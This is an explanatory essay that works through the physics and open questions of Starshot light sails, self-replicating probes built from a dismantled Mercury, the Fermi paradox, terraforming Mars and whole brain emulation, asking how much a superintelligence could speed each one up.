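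Both accounts say that no fatal flaw was found and that an enormous amount of work remains. Benford's *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* describes an array of 100 million small lasers whose light waves must stay in step, and estimates that its size and power would be about 100,000 times greater than anything that exists. Researchers have combined tens of lasers in the laboratory. The leading sail material, silicon nitride, exists in pieces measured in millimetres. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025) notes that nobody has tested a laser-driven sail in orbit.

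Cost is an obstacle too. Kelvin Long, a physicist who joined the project early, told Scientific American that laser power costs about $100 a watt and would have to fall to one to five cents. The lasers alone would cost $10 trillion at the present price and $1 billion to $5 billion at the target price. Benford thinks the price has to fall by a factor of only 100 to 1,000. Long expected a launch in 30 or 40 years, while Milner had hoped for one in 20.

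The same lasers could push heavier probes to lower speeds. For a given sail material, speed is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the mass. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) uses this rule to calculate the speeds below. The travel times are the distance divided by these speeds.

| Mass of probe | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Years to Proxima |
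|---|---|---|
| 3.6 grams | 0.2 | 21 |
| 100 grams | 0.087 | 49 |
| 1 kilogram | 0.049 | 87 |
| 100 kilograms | 0.015 | about 280 |

If the rule held for much larger masses, a 1,000-tonne ship would take about 2,700 years. Starshot is therefore a plan for sending instruments rather than people. Even then, sending data back would be difficult, because a craft of a few grams would have to aim a faint laser at Earth from more than four light years away. The goal is to return 100 kilobytes of data, which might take decades to arrive.

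### Dust and braking

A collision with one gram of dust at a fifth of the speed of light would release as much energy as about 440 tonnes of TNT. Most interstellar grains weigh far less than a billionth of a gram, and Benford cites studies in which they pass through a very thin sail and do almost no damage. The sail could also turn edge-on after the launch to hit less dust. A large ship could not rely on either method and would need a shield.

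Stopping is harder than getting up to speed. A Starshot probe would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 42 minutes, so its visit to Proxima's planets would last hours, and there would be no laser there to slow it down. A ship that brakes with rockets first has to accelerate the fuel it will use for braking. A ship might instead use a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field would push against the charged particles between the stars, but nobody has flown one.

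### Taking Mercury apart

A von Neumann probe has to stop, because it needs raw material to copy itself. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how people might send such probes to every galaxy within reach. Their plan assumes advanced AI and machines that can copy themselves, which they consider plausible "over the next few millennia":

1. Automated miners on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels. They dig up rock and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers.
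2. Factories turn half the material into solar collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, and the mining speeds up.
3. After 31 years Mercury is gone. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate satellites that captures much of the Sun's light.
4. The swarm powers launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, the part that copies itself, with a mass of 30 grams.
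5. On arrival the probe brakes, lands on an asteroid or planet and builds more replicators. These construct another swarm and launch probes at the stars of that galaxy.

People have built solar panels and small electromagnetic launchers, but not a mine or factory that runs without people, a machine that copies itself from raw rock, a launcher that can accelerate a probe to even a thousandth of the speed of light, or the rockets that would slow the probes down.

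The estimate of 31 years to build the swarm depends on exponential growth. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors supplies enough energy in five years to lift the material for nearly 700 more square kilometres. The swarm needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, so a few rounds of growth are enough. But Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that processing each batch and placing it in orbit takes only five years. If that took fifty years, building the swarm would take roughly two centuries.

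Heat may also slow the work. Only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, and the rest averages about 50 megajoules per kilogram of Mercury, several times what it takes to vaporise rock. Some of it would go into breaking chemical bonds, but the miners would have to release most of the remainder away from the planet or work more slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core but do not calculate how long cooling would take.

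The table gives their figures for launching all the probes with the swarm's whole output. They assume that the swarm converts a third of the Sun's light into useful power and that the launchers waste half of it.

| Braking | Launch mass | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Energy (joules) | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
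| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 0.5 | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 0.8 | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kilograms | 0.99 | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kilogram | 0.99 | 4.1 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them, which works only for very distant galaxies. The last column uses the mass of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 with much more cautious assumptions. His machine would have taken 500 years to copy itself. The "six hours" in the title therefore depends on a replicator about 17 million times lighter than the only design anyone had worked out in detail.

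Armstrong and Sandberg considered the efficiency of the rockets one of their two weakest assumptions. They use the relativistic form of the rocket equation,

Δv = c tanh((vₑ/c) ln(m₀/m₁))

and for fission they take vₑ to be about 4 per cent of the speed of light. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light then requires a rocket of 31 tonnes, which they round up to 35. If fission released only half as much usable energy as they assume, the rocket would weigh about 9,400 tonnes.

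The other weak assumption is about dust. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's frontal area and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light, R is about 31, so they allow for 40 probes per galaxy. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, R would be 31¹⁰, or nearly a thousand trillion. Astronomers could test this assumption without building anything. *Superintelligence 8* lists better measurements of large dust particles among the follow-up studies that Sandberg has proposed.

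They gave much less attention to the launcher. An object with constant acceleration a must travel a distance of (γ − 1)c²/a to reach the speed with Lorentz factor γ. At 40,000 times Earth's gravity, the acceleration a Starshot sail would have to survive, a launcher for half the speed of light would be 35 million kilometres long. For 99 per cent of the speed of light, it would stretch almost from the Sun to Saturn. A laser beam needs no track, but it would have to stay focused over the same distance and push probes far heavier than Starshot's.

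None of these problems shows that the plan is impossible, and Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a different component could usually replace one that failed. Their calculation is good evidence that one solar system contains enough energy and material for travel to other galaxies, but much weaker evidence about how long the preparations would take.

### The cosmic endowment

"Cosmic endowment" is Nick Bostrom's term for the matter and energy that people's descendants could eventually use. In *Superintelligence* he calculates that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest permanently out of reach. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, they could reach about 2 × 10²⁰.

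If a tenth of the roughly 10²⁰ reachable stars had a habitable planet with a billion people on it for a billion years, about 10³⁵ people could live there, each for a century. Rotating space habitats would raise the figure to perhaps 10⁴³. Bostrom also estimates how many digital lives the stars could support. A computer powered by a Dyson sphere around one star could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations a second, and a typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, so 10²⁰ stars could power about 10⁸⁵ operations. He assumes that emulating a century of human life takes about 10²⁷ operations, so that total could support at least 10⁵⁸ such lives.

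The largest figures depend on the probes, on computers close to the physical limits, and on minds that can run on those computers. They also assume that no other civilisation has claimed the stars. In a comment on *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an online excerpt from the book, a reader points out that rapidly expanding alien civilisations might leave humans with a much smaller share.

Bostrom argues that people could colonise the universe without superintelligence, using the abilities they already have, if they were united, patient and careful to avoid disasters. In *Superintelligence*, the machine would mainly speed up the process. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) likewise assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence would "accelerate the approach to technological maturity" and make space accessible to self-replicating craft.

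### Whether machines could copy themselves

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that "any task that can be performed, can be automated". An acorn is some evidence for this, since it weighs a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. But it needs soil, air and water that other living things have prepared. A replicator on an asteroid would have to refine metals and make its own motors and computer chips, which people now do with factories and suppliers in many countries.

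Industrial civilisation as a whole makes all its own parts, so a large enough system can copy itself. Nobody knows how small such a system can be. Molecular manufacturing, if it works, might allow a tiny one. If the minimum were thousands of tonnes, self-replication would still be possible, but sending the system to other stars would take far more energy and time.

Copying errors could also stop self-replicating probes from spreading. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) states that the probes keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail. If each probe builds ten copies and two of them work, the population doubles in each generation. The paper also cites Axel Kowald's argument that errors could build up over many generations until the probes stop working, as harmful mutations can in living things.

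Bostrom answers that a probe could check its software many times and use error-correcting codes, which make the chance of an undetected mistake as small as the designer likes. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also needs only two or three generations, because each swarm launches probes directly at distant targets. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fatal fault, 22 per cent of the lines would survive after 150 generations, compared with 98 per cent after two. These are good answers for software but weaker ones for hardware, which would have to start working again after a flight of millions or billions of years. The longest-running spacecraft so far have lasted about half a century.

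### The absence of alien probes

If self-replicating probes are practical, another civilisation might have sent them already. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in a million years, and the galaxy is about ten billion years old. In 1975 Michael Hart argued that the absence of aliens on Earth is evidence that no other civilisation capable of such expansion exists. Frank Tipler applied the argument to self-reproducing probes in 1980. The puzzle is greater if other galaxies are included. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies.

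Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that advanced civilisations would avoid building probes that might multiply out of control. That explanation requires every civilisation to make the same choice. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) reports that critics call this assumption the "monocultural fallacy". A single group that wanted to expand, or to escape from everyone else, could fill a galaxy.

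The probes may also be here unnoticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machine civilisations might expand without producing anything astronomers could easily recognise. Armstrong and Sandberg agree that hiding would be fairly easy. The idea is hard to test because an undetected probe looks the same as an absent one.

A more convincing reply is that there may be few or no other civilisations. In 2018 Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life and intelligence. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model in which advanced life appears rarely at first and then much more often, which would make humanity one of the earliest civilisations.

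The silence counts more heavily against the probes if other civilisations are likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the probes are feasible, and that any civilisation able to build them would have arrived here visibly by now. If that person is 90 per cent sure that an early enough civilisation existed, the silence should lower the 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If they are only 10 per cent sure, it should fall only to about 47 per cent. Since nobody can estimate the chance of such a civilisation well, the absence of alien probes is a reason for some doubt but not a strong argument that such probes are impossible.

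### What more intelligence would speed up

A superintelligence should be good at solving many of the problems that stopped Starshot, such as designing sails, keeping them stable in a beam and correcting the laser for turbulence in the air. If it also ran automated factories, it could make lasers cheaper. The project would still need funding, and other countries would have to tolerate a 100-gigawatt laser, which is also a weapon.

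With Long's 30 to 40 years of development and about 25 years for the flight and the returning signal, the first data would arrive after 55 to 65 years. If a superintelligence cut development to five years but the flight took just as long, the data would arrive after about 30. The speed premise is therefore plausible for a tiny probe to the nearest star, if "quickly" means decades. For a ship carrying people, it requires an industry far larger than today's and growth as fast as Armstrong and Sandberg imagine on Mercury. Settling the galaxy would take even a superintelligence at least tens of thousands of years after the first launch.

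Only travel faster than light would remove that limit. A better sail or a fusion rocket would use known physical laws, but under those laws a ship would need infinite energy to reach the speed of light. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre proposed a theoretical way around this, in which space contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it. His solution requires negative energy of a kind and amount that nobody knows how to produce.

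Any method would also disturb the order of cause and effect. If a signal takes a time Δt to travel at speed u, an observer moving in the same direction at speed v measures the time between its departure and arrival as

Δt′ = γΔt(1 − uv/c²)

For a signal at four times the speed of light and an observer at half the speed of light, the bracket equals −1, so the observer finds that the signal arrived before it left. According to relativity, two such signals could carry a message into the sender's own past. A superintelligence could send people to the stars faster than light only if relativity is wrong or incomplete in a way that allows it. Another comment on *How big is the cosmic endowment* adds that faster-than-light travel would make the lack of any sign of aliens more surprising, because aliens from farther away could have arrived by now.

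## Terraforming Mars

Terraforming means changing another planet's environment so that life from Earth could survive there without life-support systems. Most research on it concerns Mars, which spacecraft can reach in well under a year. Travel time therefore matters much less than it would for a trip to another star, but terraforming the planet would take enormous quantities of gas and energy.

The word covers four goals that differ greatly in difficulty: warmth, pressure, breathable air and protection from radiation. Mars has an average temperature of about −63 °C. Its atmosphere is almost entirely carbon dioxide, with a pressure of about 6 millibars, compared with about 1,000 millibars, or 1 bar, at sea level on Earth. The mass of gas that produces a surface pressure P is

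M = PA/g

where A is the planet's surface area and g is the strength of its gravity. For 1 bar on Mars, this gives 10⁵ × 1.44 × 10¹⁴ / 3.71, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. That is some 160 times the planet's present atmosphere and about three-quarters of the mass of Earth's.

The table shows how much gas each goal requires. Most of the thresholds come from *Terraforming Mars* (Turyshev, 2026), and the radiation threshold comes from *The case for Mars terraforming research* (DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues, 2025).

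| Goal | Rough threshold | Mass of gas (kilograms) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 30 °C warmer, so that some ice melts in summer | Very little, if engineered dust traps the heat |
| Pressure | 63 millibars, above which water no longer boils at body temperature | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Protection from radiation | 100 millibars, for levels like those in an airliner | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Breathable air | 210 millibars of oxygen | 8.2 × 10¹⁷ |
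| Breathable air with less risk of fire | The same oxygen plus 500 millibars of nitrogen | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |

### The shortage of carbon dioxide

The simplest plan is to release the carbon dioxide that Mars already has, which would thicken the atmosphere and trap heat. *Inventory of CO2 available for terraforming Mars* (Jakosky and Edwards, 2018) uses two decades of spacecraft data to estimate how much there is. Vaporising the frozen carbon dioxide at the south pole would roughly double the pressure, to about 12 millibars. Carbonate rocks near the surface might plausibly yield another 12 millibars. Grains of soil may hold up to 40 more, but releasing it all would require heating the soil of the whole planet to a depth of 100 metres.

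Jakosky and Edwards took 20 millibars as a realistic maximum for the carbon dioxide that could be added to Mars's atmosphere. That much would warm the planet by less than 10 °C, while stable liquid water would require about 60 °C of warming and roughly 1 bar of carbon dioxide. Most of the planet's early atmosphere has escaped into space. Setting off nuclear explosions at the poles, as Elon Musk has suggested, would therefore achieve little.

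They ruled out only terraforming that uses present-day technology. Carbonates deep in the crust might hold more than 1 bar of carbon dioxide, but nobody knows how much is there, and only an enormous mining industry could reach it. Importing gas would also be very hard. Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues (2026) calculate in *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* that adding a tenth to the present atmosphere by redirecting asteroids would take about 10¹³ watts, half the world's current rate of energy use, for 35 years. Importing a full bar in the same time would take about 1,600 times as much power.

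### Engineered dust

Warming the planet without thickening its atmosphere looks much easier. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation mainly at wavelengths near 15 micrometres, so most of the planet's heat escapes at other wavelengths, especially around 10 and 22 micrometres. *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles* (Ansari, Kite et al., 2024) proposed blocking heat at these wavelengths with tiny rods of aluminium or iron. Each rod would be about 9 micrometres long, close to half the wavelength of much of the escaping heat, so it would scatter and absorb that heat strongly. The rods would scatter sunlight mostly forwards, so it would still reach the ground.

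In their climate models, 160 milligrams of rods above each square metre warmed Mars by at least 30 °C. Over the whole planet, that is about 23 million tonnes. To keep a mass m in the air when particles last for an average time τ, people have to release

m/τ

If the rods stay in the atmosphere for ten years, this is about 2.3 million tonnes a year. Ansari and colleagues give the rate as 30 litres of metal a second, about the flow of 30 garden sprinklers. Each kilogram of rods in the atmosphere would warm Mars more than 5,000 times as effectively as a kilogram of the best artificial greenhouse gases.

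Dust can warm Mars by 35 °C because sunlight provides the energy. A surface that much warmer gives off about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts more heat, nearly 700 times humanity's energy use, and the particles only have to stop enough of it from escaping to space.

The weakest part of the calculation is the lifetime of the particles. Ansari and colleagues assumed ten years and placed a fixed layer of rods in the model, without simulating how winds would spread them. *Atmospheric dynamics of IR-active particles released from Mars' surface* (2025) added moving particles to the same climate model, and Kite and colleagues report that the interactions between heating and wind now look manageable. But *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming* (2026) points out that earlier three-dimensional studies assumed either a fixed layer or a continuous supply of particles to replace those that fell out.

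Nobody has measured how long such particles would last in Martian conditions. Natural dust from global storms takes about three months to clear. If the rods lasted only that long, people would have to release 40 times as much metal as with a ten-year lifetime. Kite and colleagues describe more efficient designs that would need 60 litres a second for 35 °C of warming if the particles lasted one year. They consider the method unworkable on a global scale if the lifetime is under six months. The particles might clump together well before then, and the clumps might cool the planet. Estimates of how long metal particles would take to clump range from weeks to years, depending on how much electric charge the natural dust carries.

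Manufacturing would be difficult too. The 2024 proposal needs about a thousandth of Earth's metal production, and all the machines now on the surface of Mars use less than a kilowatt in total. Kite and colleagues estimate that 35 °C of warming would cost roughly $14 billion to $45 billion a year, assuming the price of delivering a kilogram to the Martian surface falls from about $100,000 to $2,000.

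Warming small areas would be easier. A three-centimetre layer of aerogel (a very light, transparent insulator) can warm the ground beneath it by more than 60 °C. Turyshev concludes that covered habitats are plausible with near-term industry, but he finds no credible way to give Mars a breathable open atmosphere without a planet-wide industry working for centuries.

### The time needed to make oxygen

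DeBenedictis and colleagues divide terraforming into three phases: warming the planet, introducing hardy microbes, and letting plants and microbes build up oxygen. They suggest a final atmosphere of 100 millibars of oxygen, which they describe as breathable. This seems too optimistic. Water vapour in the lungs has a pressure of about 63 millibars whatever the pressure outside, which would leave 37 millibars for oxygen, compared with about 57 at the summit of Everest. The calculations below therefore use Turyshev's 210 millibars.

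Making a kilogram of oxygen from water takes at least 14.8 million joules, so making the 8.2 × 10¹⁷ kilograms Mars would need takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ joules. Mars receives about 2.1 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight, and if all of it went into making oxygen, the job would take 18 years. In 2001 Christopher McKay of NASA and Margarita Marinova put the efficiency of Earth's biosphere at about 0.01 per cent and estimated that an equally efficient biosphere on Mars would need more than 100,000 years. At that efficiency, the figures here give 180,000 years.

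Other estimates are lower. DeBenedictis and colleagues, who include McKay, write that photosynthesis alone would take "millennia" to produce their target of 100 millibars. *An Introduction to Mars Terraforming, 2025 Workshop Summary* (2025) gives 10,000 years for a planet-wide atmosphere. If its target is also 100 millibars, the biosphere would have to be about nine times as efficient as McKay and Marinova assumed.

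Photosynthesis might also run out of carbon dioxide. Plants take up one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they release, and the oxygen stays in the air only if the dead plants do not decay. The 20 millibars of accessible carbon dioxide could therefore yield only about 15 millibars of oxygen. Microbes might use sulphates or iron oxides instead, but nobody knows whether Mars has enough of these within reach.

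Industry could split water directly, which would use roughly a fifth of the known ice on Mars. Ejecting the leftover hydrogen into space would add about a tenth to the energy required. The table compares the times, ignoring losses except where it gives an efficiency.

| Method | Years to make 210 millibars of oxygen |
|---|---|
| Photosynthesis using 0.01 per cent of the sunlight | 180,000 |
| Photosynthesis using 0.1 per cent | 18,000 |
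| Industry with 20 times the world's present energy use | 1,000 |
| Industry with 200 times the world's present energy use | 100 |
| Solar panels over the whole planet, 20 per cent efficient | 90 |

Self-replicating machines would make the faster methods conceivable. If the first factories ran on a gigawatt and the industry kept doubling, its energy use would pass 200 times the world's after 22 doublings. At two years per doubling, that would take 44 years, and Mars could have breathable air about a century later. At ten years per doubling, the growth alone would take 220 years.

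A swarm of solar collectors built from Mercury could supply the energy much sooner, but heat would then limit how fast the work could go. If every joule stored in making oxygen released another joule as heat on Mars, making the oxygen in about 24 years would double the heat the planet gives off and raise its average temperature to about −23 °C. Finishing ten times faster would heat the surface to about 110 °C. Making Mars breathable within decades would therefore require self-replicating industry on an enormous scale, and even then the work could hardly take much less than a decade unless the factories released their heat elsewhere.

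People could live inside domes much earlier. A dome 100 metres high needs about 13 kilograms of oxygen per square metre of ground to reach 100 millibars, compared with 2,700 for the open planet. DeBenedictis and colleagues estimate that photosynthesis or electrolysis could fill such a dome in one or two years.

### Which delays intelligence could shorten

Many of the delays come from ignorance. Engineers don't know which particles would stay in the air, whether those particles would harm people's lungs, or how to run a complex factory on Mars without people. Biologists know of microbes that can survive each of the planet's hazards separately, but none that could grow in open soil, where they would face all of them at once. *World Models Are the Right Foundation for Simulating Mars Terraforming* (2026) calls terraforming a "multi-century control problem" and argues that current simulations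 are not good enough for planning it.

A superintelligence could probably design better particles, microbes and climate models. It could also correct the climate as it changed, which matters because chaos limits detailed forecasts. But some of the data it would need must be collected on Mars. Estimates of particle clumping depend on the electric charge of Martian dust, and a European sensor meant to measure electric fields there was lost when the Schiaparelli lander crashed in 2016. Good opportunities to launch a replacement come about every 26 months. Kite and colleagues also want small, reversible tests on Mars before anyone tries to warm the planet, since even sophisticated climate models can be wrong.

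Other delays come from the planet itself, and they vary enormously. Mars has no ocean and little air to store heat, so its surface temperature adjusts to a change in heating within days or months. The frozen carbon dioxide at the poles could take up to 1,000 years to vaporise, because engineered dust warms the poles less efficiently, although orbiting mirrors could speed this up. Heat moves through soil even more slowly. The time it takes to reach a depth L is roughly

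t ≈ L²/κ

where κ, the soil's thermal diffusivity, is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ square metres per second. The first metre takes less than a year, but 100 metres takes about 8,000. A machine could get around this only by digging up the soil or drilling into it, which again requires a huge industry.

The speed premise is therefore fairly plausible for the first goal, warming Mars. DeBenedictis and colleagues think people could warm the planet by 30 °C well within a century, and a superintelligence might do it sooner if a suitable particle exists. They say full terraforming would take centuries at least.

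### Whether to search for life first

Even if the engineering were easy, people would disagree about whether to terraform Mars. *What We Could Lose Trying to Make Mars Habitable* (Koeppel, Roelofs et al., 2026) argues that warming the planet now would destroy evidence that scientists have barely begun to study. Layers of polar ice record up to 30 million years of climate history, and buried ice elsewhere may extend the record by another 470 million. No mission has taken a core from any of this ice. The ice and the salty water at its edges may also be the best places to look for living microbes.

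They expect warming to melt or vaporise ice within a few years and disturb the layers irreversibly. Kite and colleagues cite early modelling in which buried ice stays largely stable, but they warn that this result depends on the model's assumptions and that changes to the water cycle could take decades or more to reverse. Better models could settle this part of the dispute, but some conflict would remain because the purpose of warming Mars is to melt some of its ice.

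Supporters of terraforming research mostly agree that the search for life should come first. DeBenedictis and colleagues add that astronauts will bring far more microbes to Mars than robots have, whether or not anyone terraforms it. They see this as a reason to search thoroughly and soon, with help from human outposts, and to protect any life found. But NASA's plan to bring Martian samples back to Earth was cancelled in January 2026. China plans a sample-return mission for 2028.

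A superintelligence could speed up the search by designing better drills and instruments. It could not prove that Mars is lifeless without looking everywhere, including deep underground, so people would still have to decide how much searching is enough. That depends partly on how bad they think it would be to wipe out the only known life from another world. Some people also believe that Mars should stay a wilderness even if it is lifeless, so no search result would resolve their objection to terraforming.

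It is also unclear who should decide whether to terraform Mars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids "harmful contamination" of other worlds, but Koeppel and colleagues point out that the international guidelines based on it cover stray microbes and do not explicitly address deliberate changes to a planet's climate. They want new rules before private projects go further. Kite and colleagues expect global warming of Mars to be at least decades away, and they see the delay as time for research and debate. There would be less time for both if a superintelligence could warm the planet much sooner.

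## Mind uploading

Unlike terraforming, copying a human mind onto a computer would not require planet-wide industry, since a brain weighs only about 1.4 kilograms. The main obstacles are measuring and understanding the brain, so a superintelligence might make faster progress on this than on terraforming.

The technical form of uploading is whole brain emulation, which means running a model of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divide the work into three steps:

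1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with a powerful microscope.
2. **Interpret.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons connect, and estimates the numbers that the model needs.
3. **Simulate.** A computer runs the model, which receives signals from a simulated body and sends signals back.

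With present methods the scan destroys the brain.

An emulation has to do more than behave like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain by its state x, which changes in response to an input I and produces an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation of a brain only has to give nearly the same output as the brain for the same input. An emulation must also follow the same rule to produce that output, so that it behaves as the brain does for the same reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

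No emulation could match its original exactly for long, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a less strict standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's random noise. The emulation might then make different choices from the original, but only choices the original could have made.

### How much detail an emulation needs

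To emulate a brain, people would need to know what its parts are and how each part affects its neighbours, but not how the brain produces thought. They would also need to know which parts matter. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. The table shows the more detailed ones.

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
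| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of the cell |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8–9 | Also how proteins fit together and where they are in the cell |
| 10–11 | Individual molecules, and then quantum interactions |

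In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most experts seemed to favour levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

Mind uploading depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system's behavior at one level can be reproduced without simulating the finer levels below it. For example, a computer's logic does not depend on the exact current in each wire, so an emulator can copy the logic and ignore the currents. Turbulent flow lacks scale separation because its smallest eddies also matter. If brains resembled turbulence at every level above the atom, emulating one would be impossible in practice. Brains work reliably despite a lot of molecular noise, which is some reason for optimism. But experimenters have also changed an animal's decision by stimulating a single neuron,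 so small disturbances can sometimes have large effects. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the necessary level of detail as unresolved.

### Worms and flies

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011 and has produced a virtual worm that can crawl but cannot yet learn or follow a chemical trail. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards food, but researchers still have no recording that covers 90 per cent of a worm's neurons at once.

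The map was not enough because neurons also release molecules that act on distant cells without any synapse between them. In one experiment on the worm, researchers activated neurons with light, one at a time, and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. The signals often took different routes from those the map predicted.

Fruit flies have far more neurons, but their maps have led to more useful models. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the first map of a whole adult fly brain. The finished version contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model the same year. In models of this type, the voltage Vᵢ of neuron i follows an equation such as

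τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + w Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly the neuron returns to it, and sⱼ(t) represents recent firing by neuron j. Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if they inhibit. When Vᵢ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same properties and found the single constant w by trial and error. Even so, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and touches, and identified pathways for feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about what a fly's brain does.

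In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a virtual body and released a video of a fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. The company's chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that neuroscientists objected because the brain model only sent a few commands, such as "go forward" or "groom", to software already programmed to move the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into movement, and Eon had simulated none of them. A short script with rules such as "if there is dust, groom" would have produced much the same video. In its account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones, and that its team chose the links between brain and body by hand.

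In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed how misleading such videos can be. They connected the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of six legs. The virtual fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs. Only the added network learned, and the researchers argue that randomly connected neurons would have worked as well as the worm's. Lifelike movement is therefore very weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. Predictions about particular neurons, like those of Shiu's model, are much better evidence because experimenters can check them.

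In September 2026, researchers published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The map includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked. Within days, programmers were using versions of it to play video games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not connect sensation to movement through the fly's own wiring. The one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber worked on only one song and hardly used its eyes.

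### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

The largest detailed map of any mammal's brain covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The MICrONS project published it in April 2025 in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The team first recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and scanned the same tissue and found about 500 million synapses. The data take up about 1.6 million gigabytes.

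The size of the data follows from the resolution. The 2007 workshop thought that a scan would have to distinguish blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A cubic millimetre contains 8 × 10¹⁴ such blocks, and at two bytes for each block, the images take 1.6 petabytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the total is

1.6 × 10¹⁵ × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ bytes

or roughly two zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 2.8. They add that AI-based compression can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would leave about 15 exabytes. The finished wiring diagram would be far smaller. A list of 10¹⁴ synapses, with 20 bytes for each, needs only about two petabytes, so nobody would have to keep all the images.

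Tracing the neurons may be harder than storing the pictures. People spent a combined 33 working years correcting the first version of the FlyWire map. At the same rate per neuron, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 20 million working years, and human neurons are much larger and more complicated. Software has already reduced this labour considerably. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, which would put a human brain at $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling towards $1 by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion.

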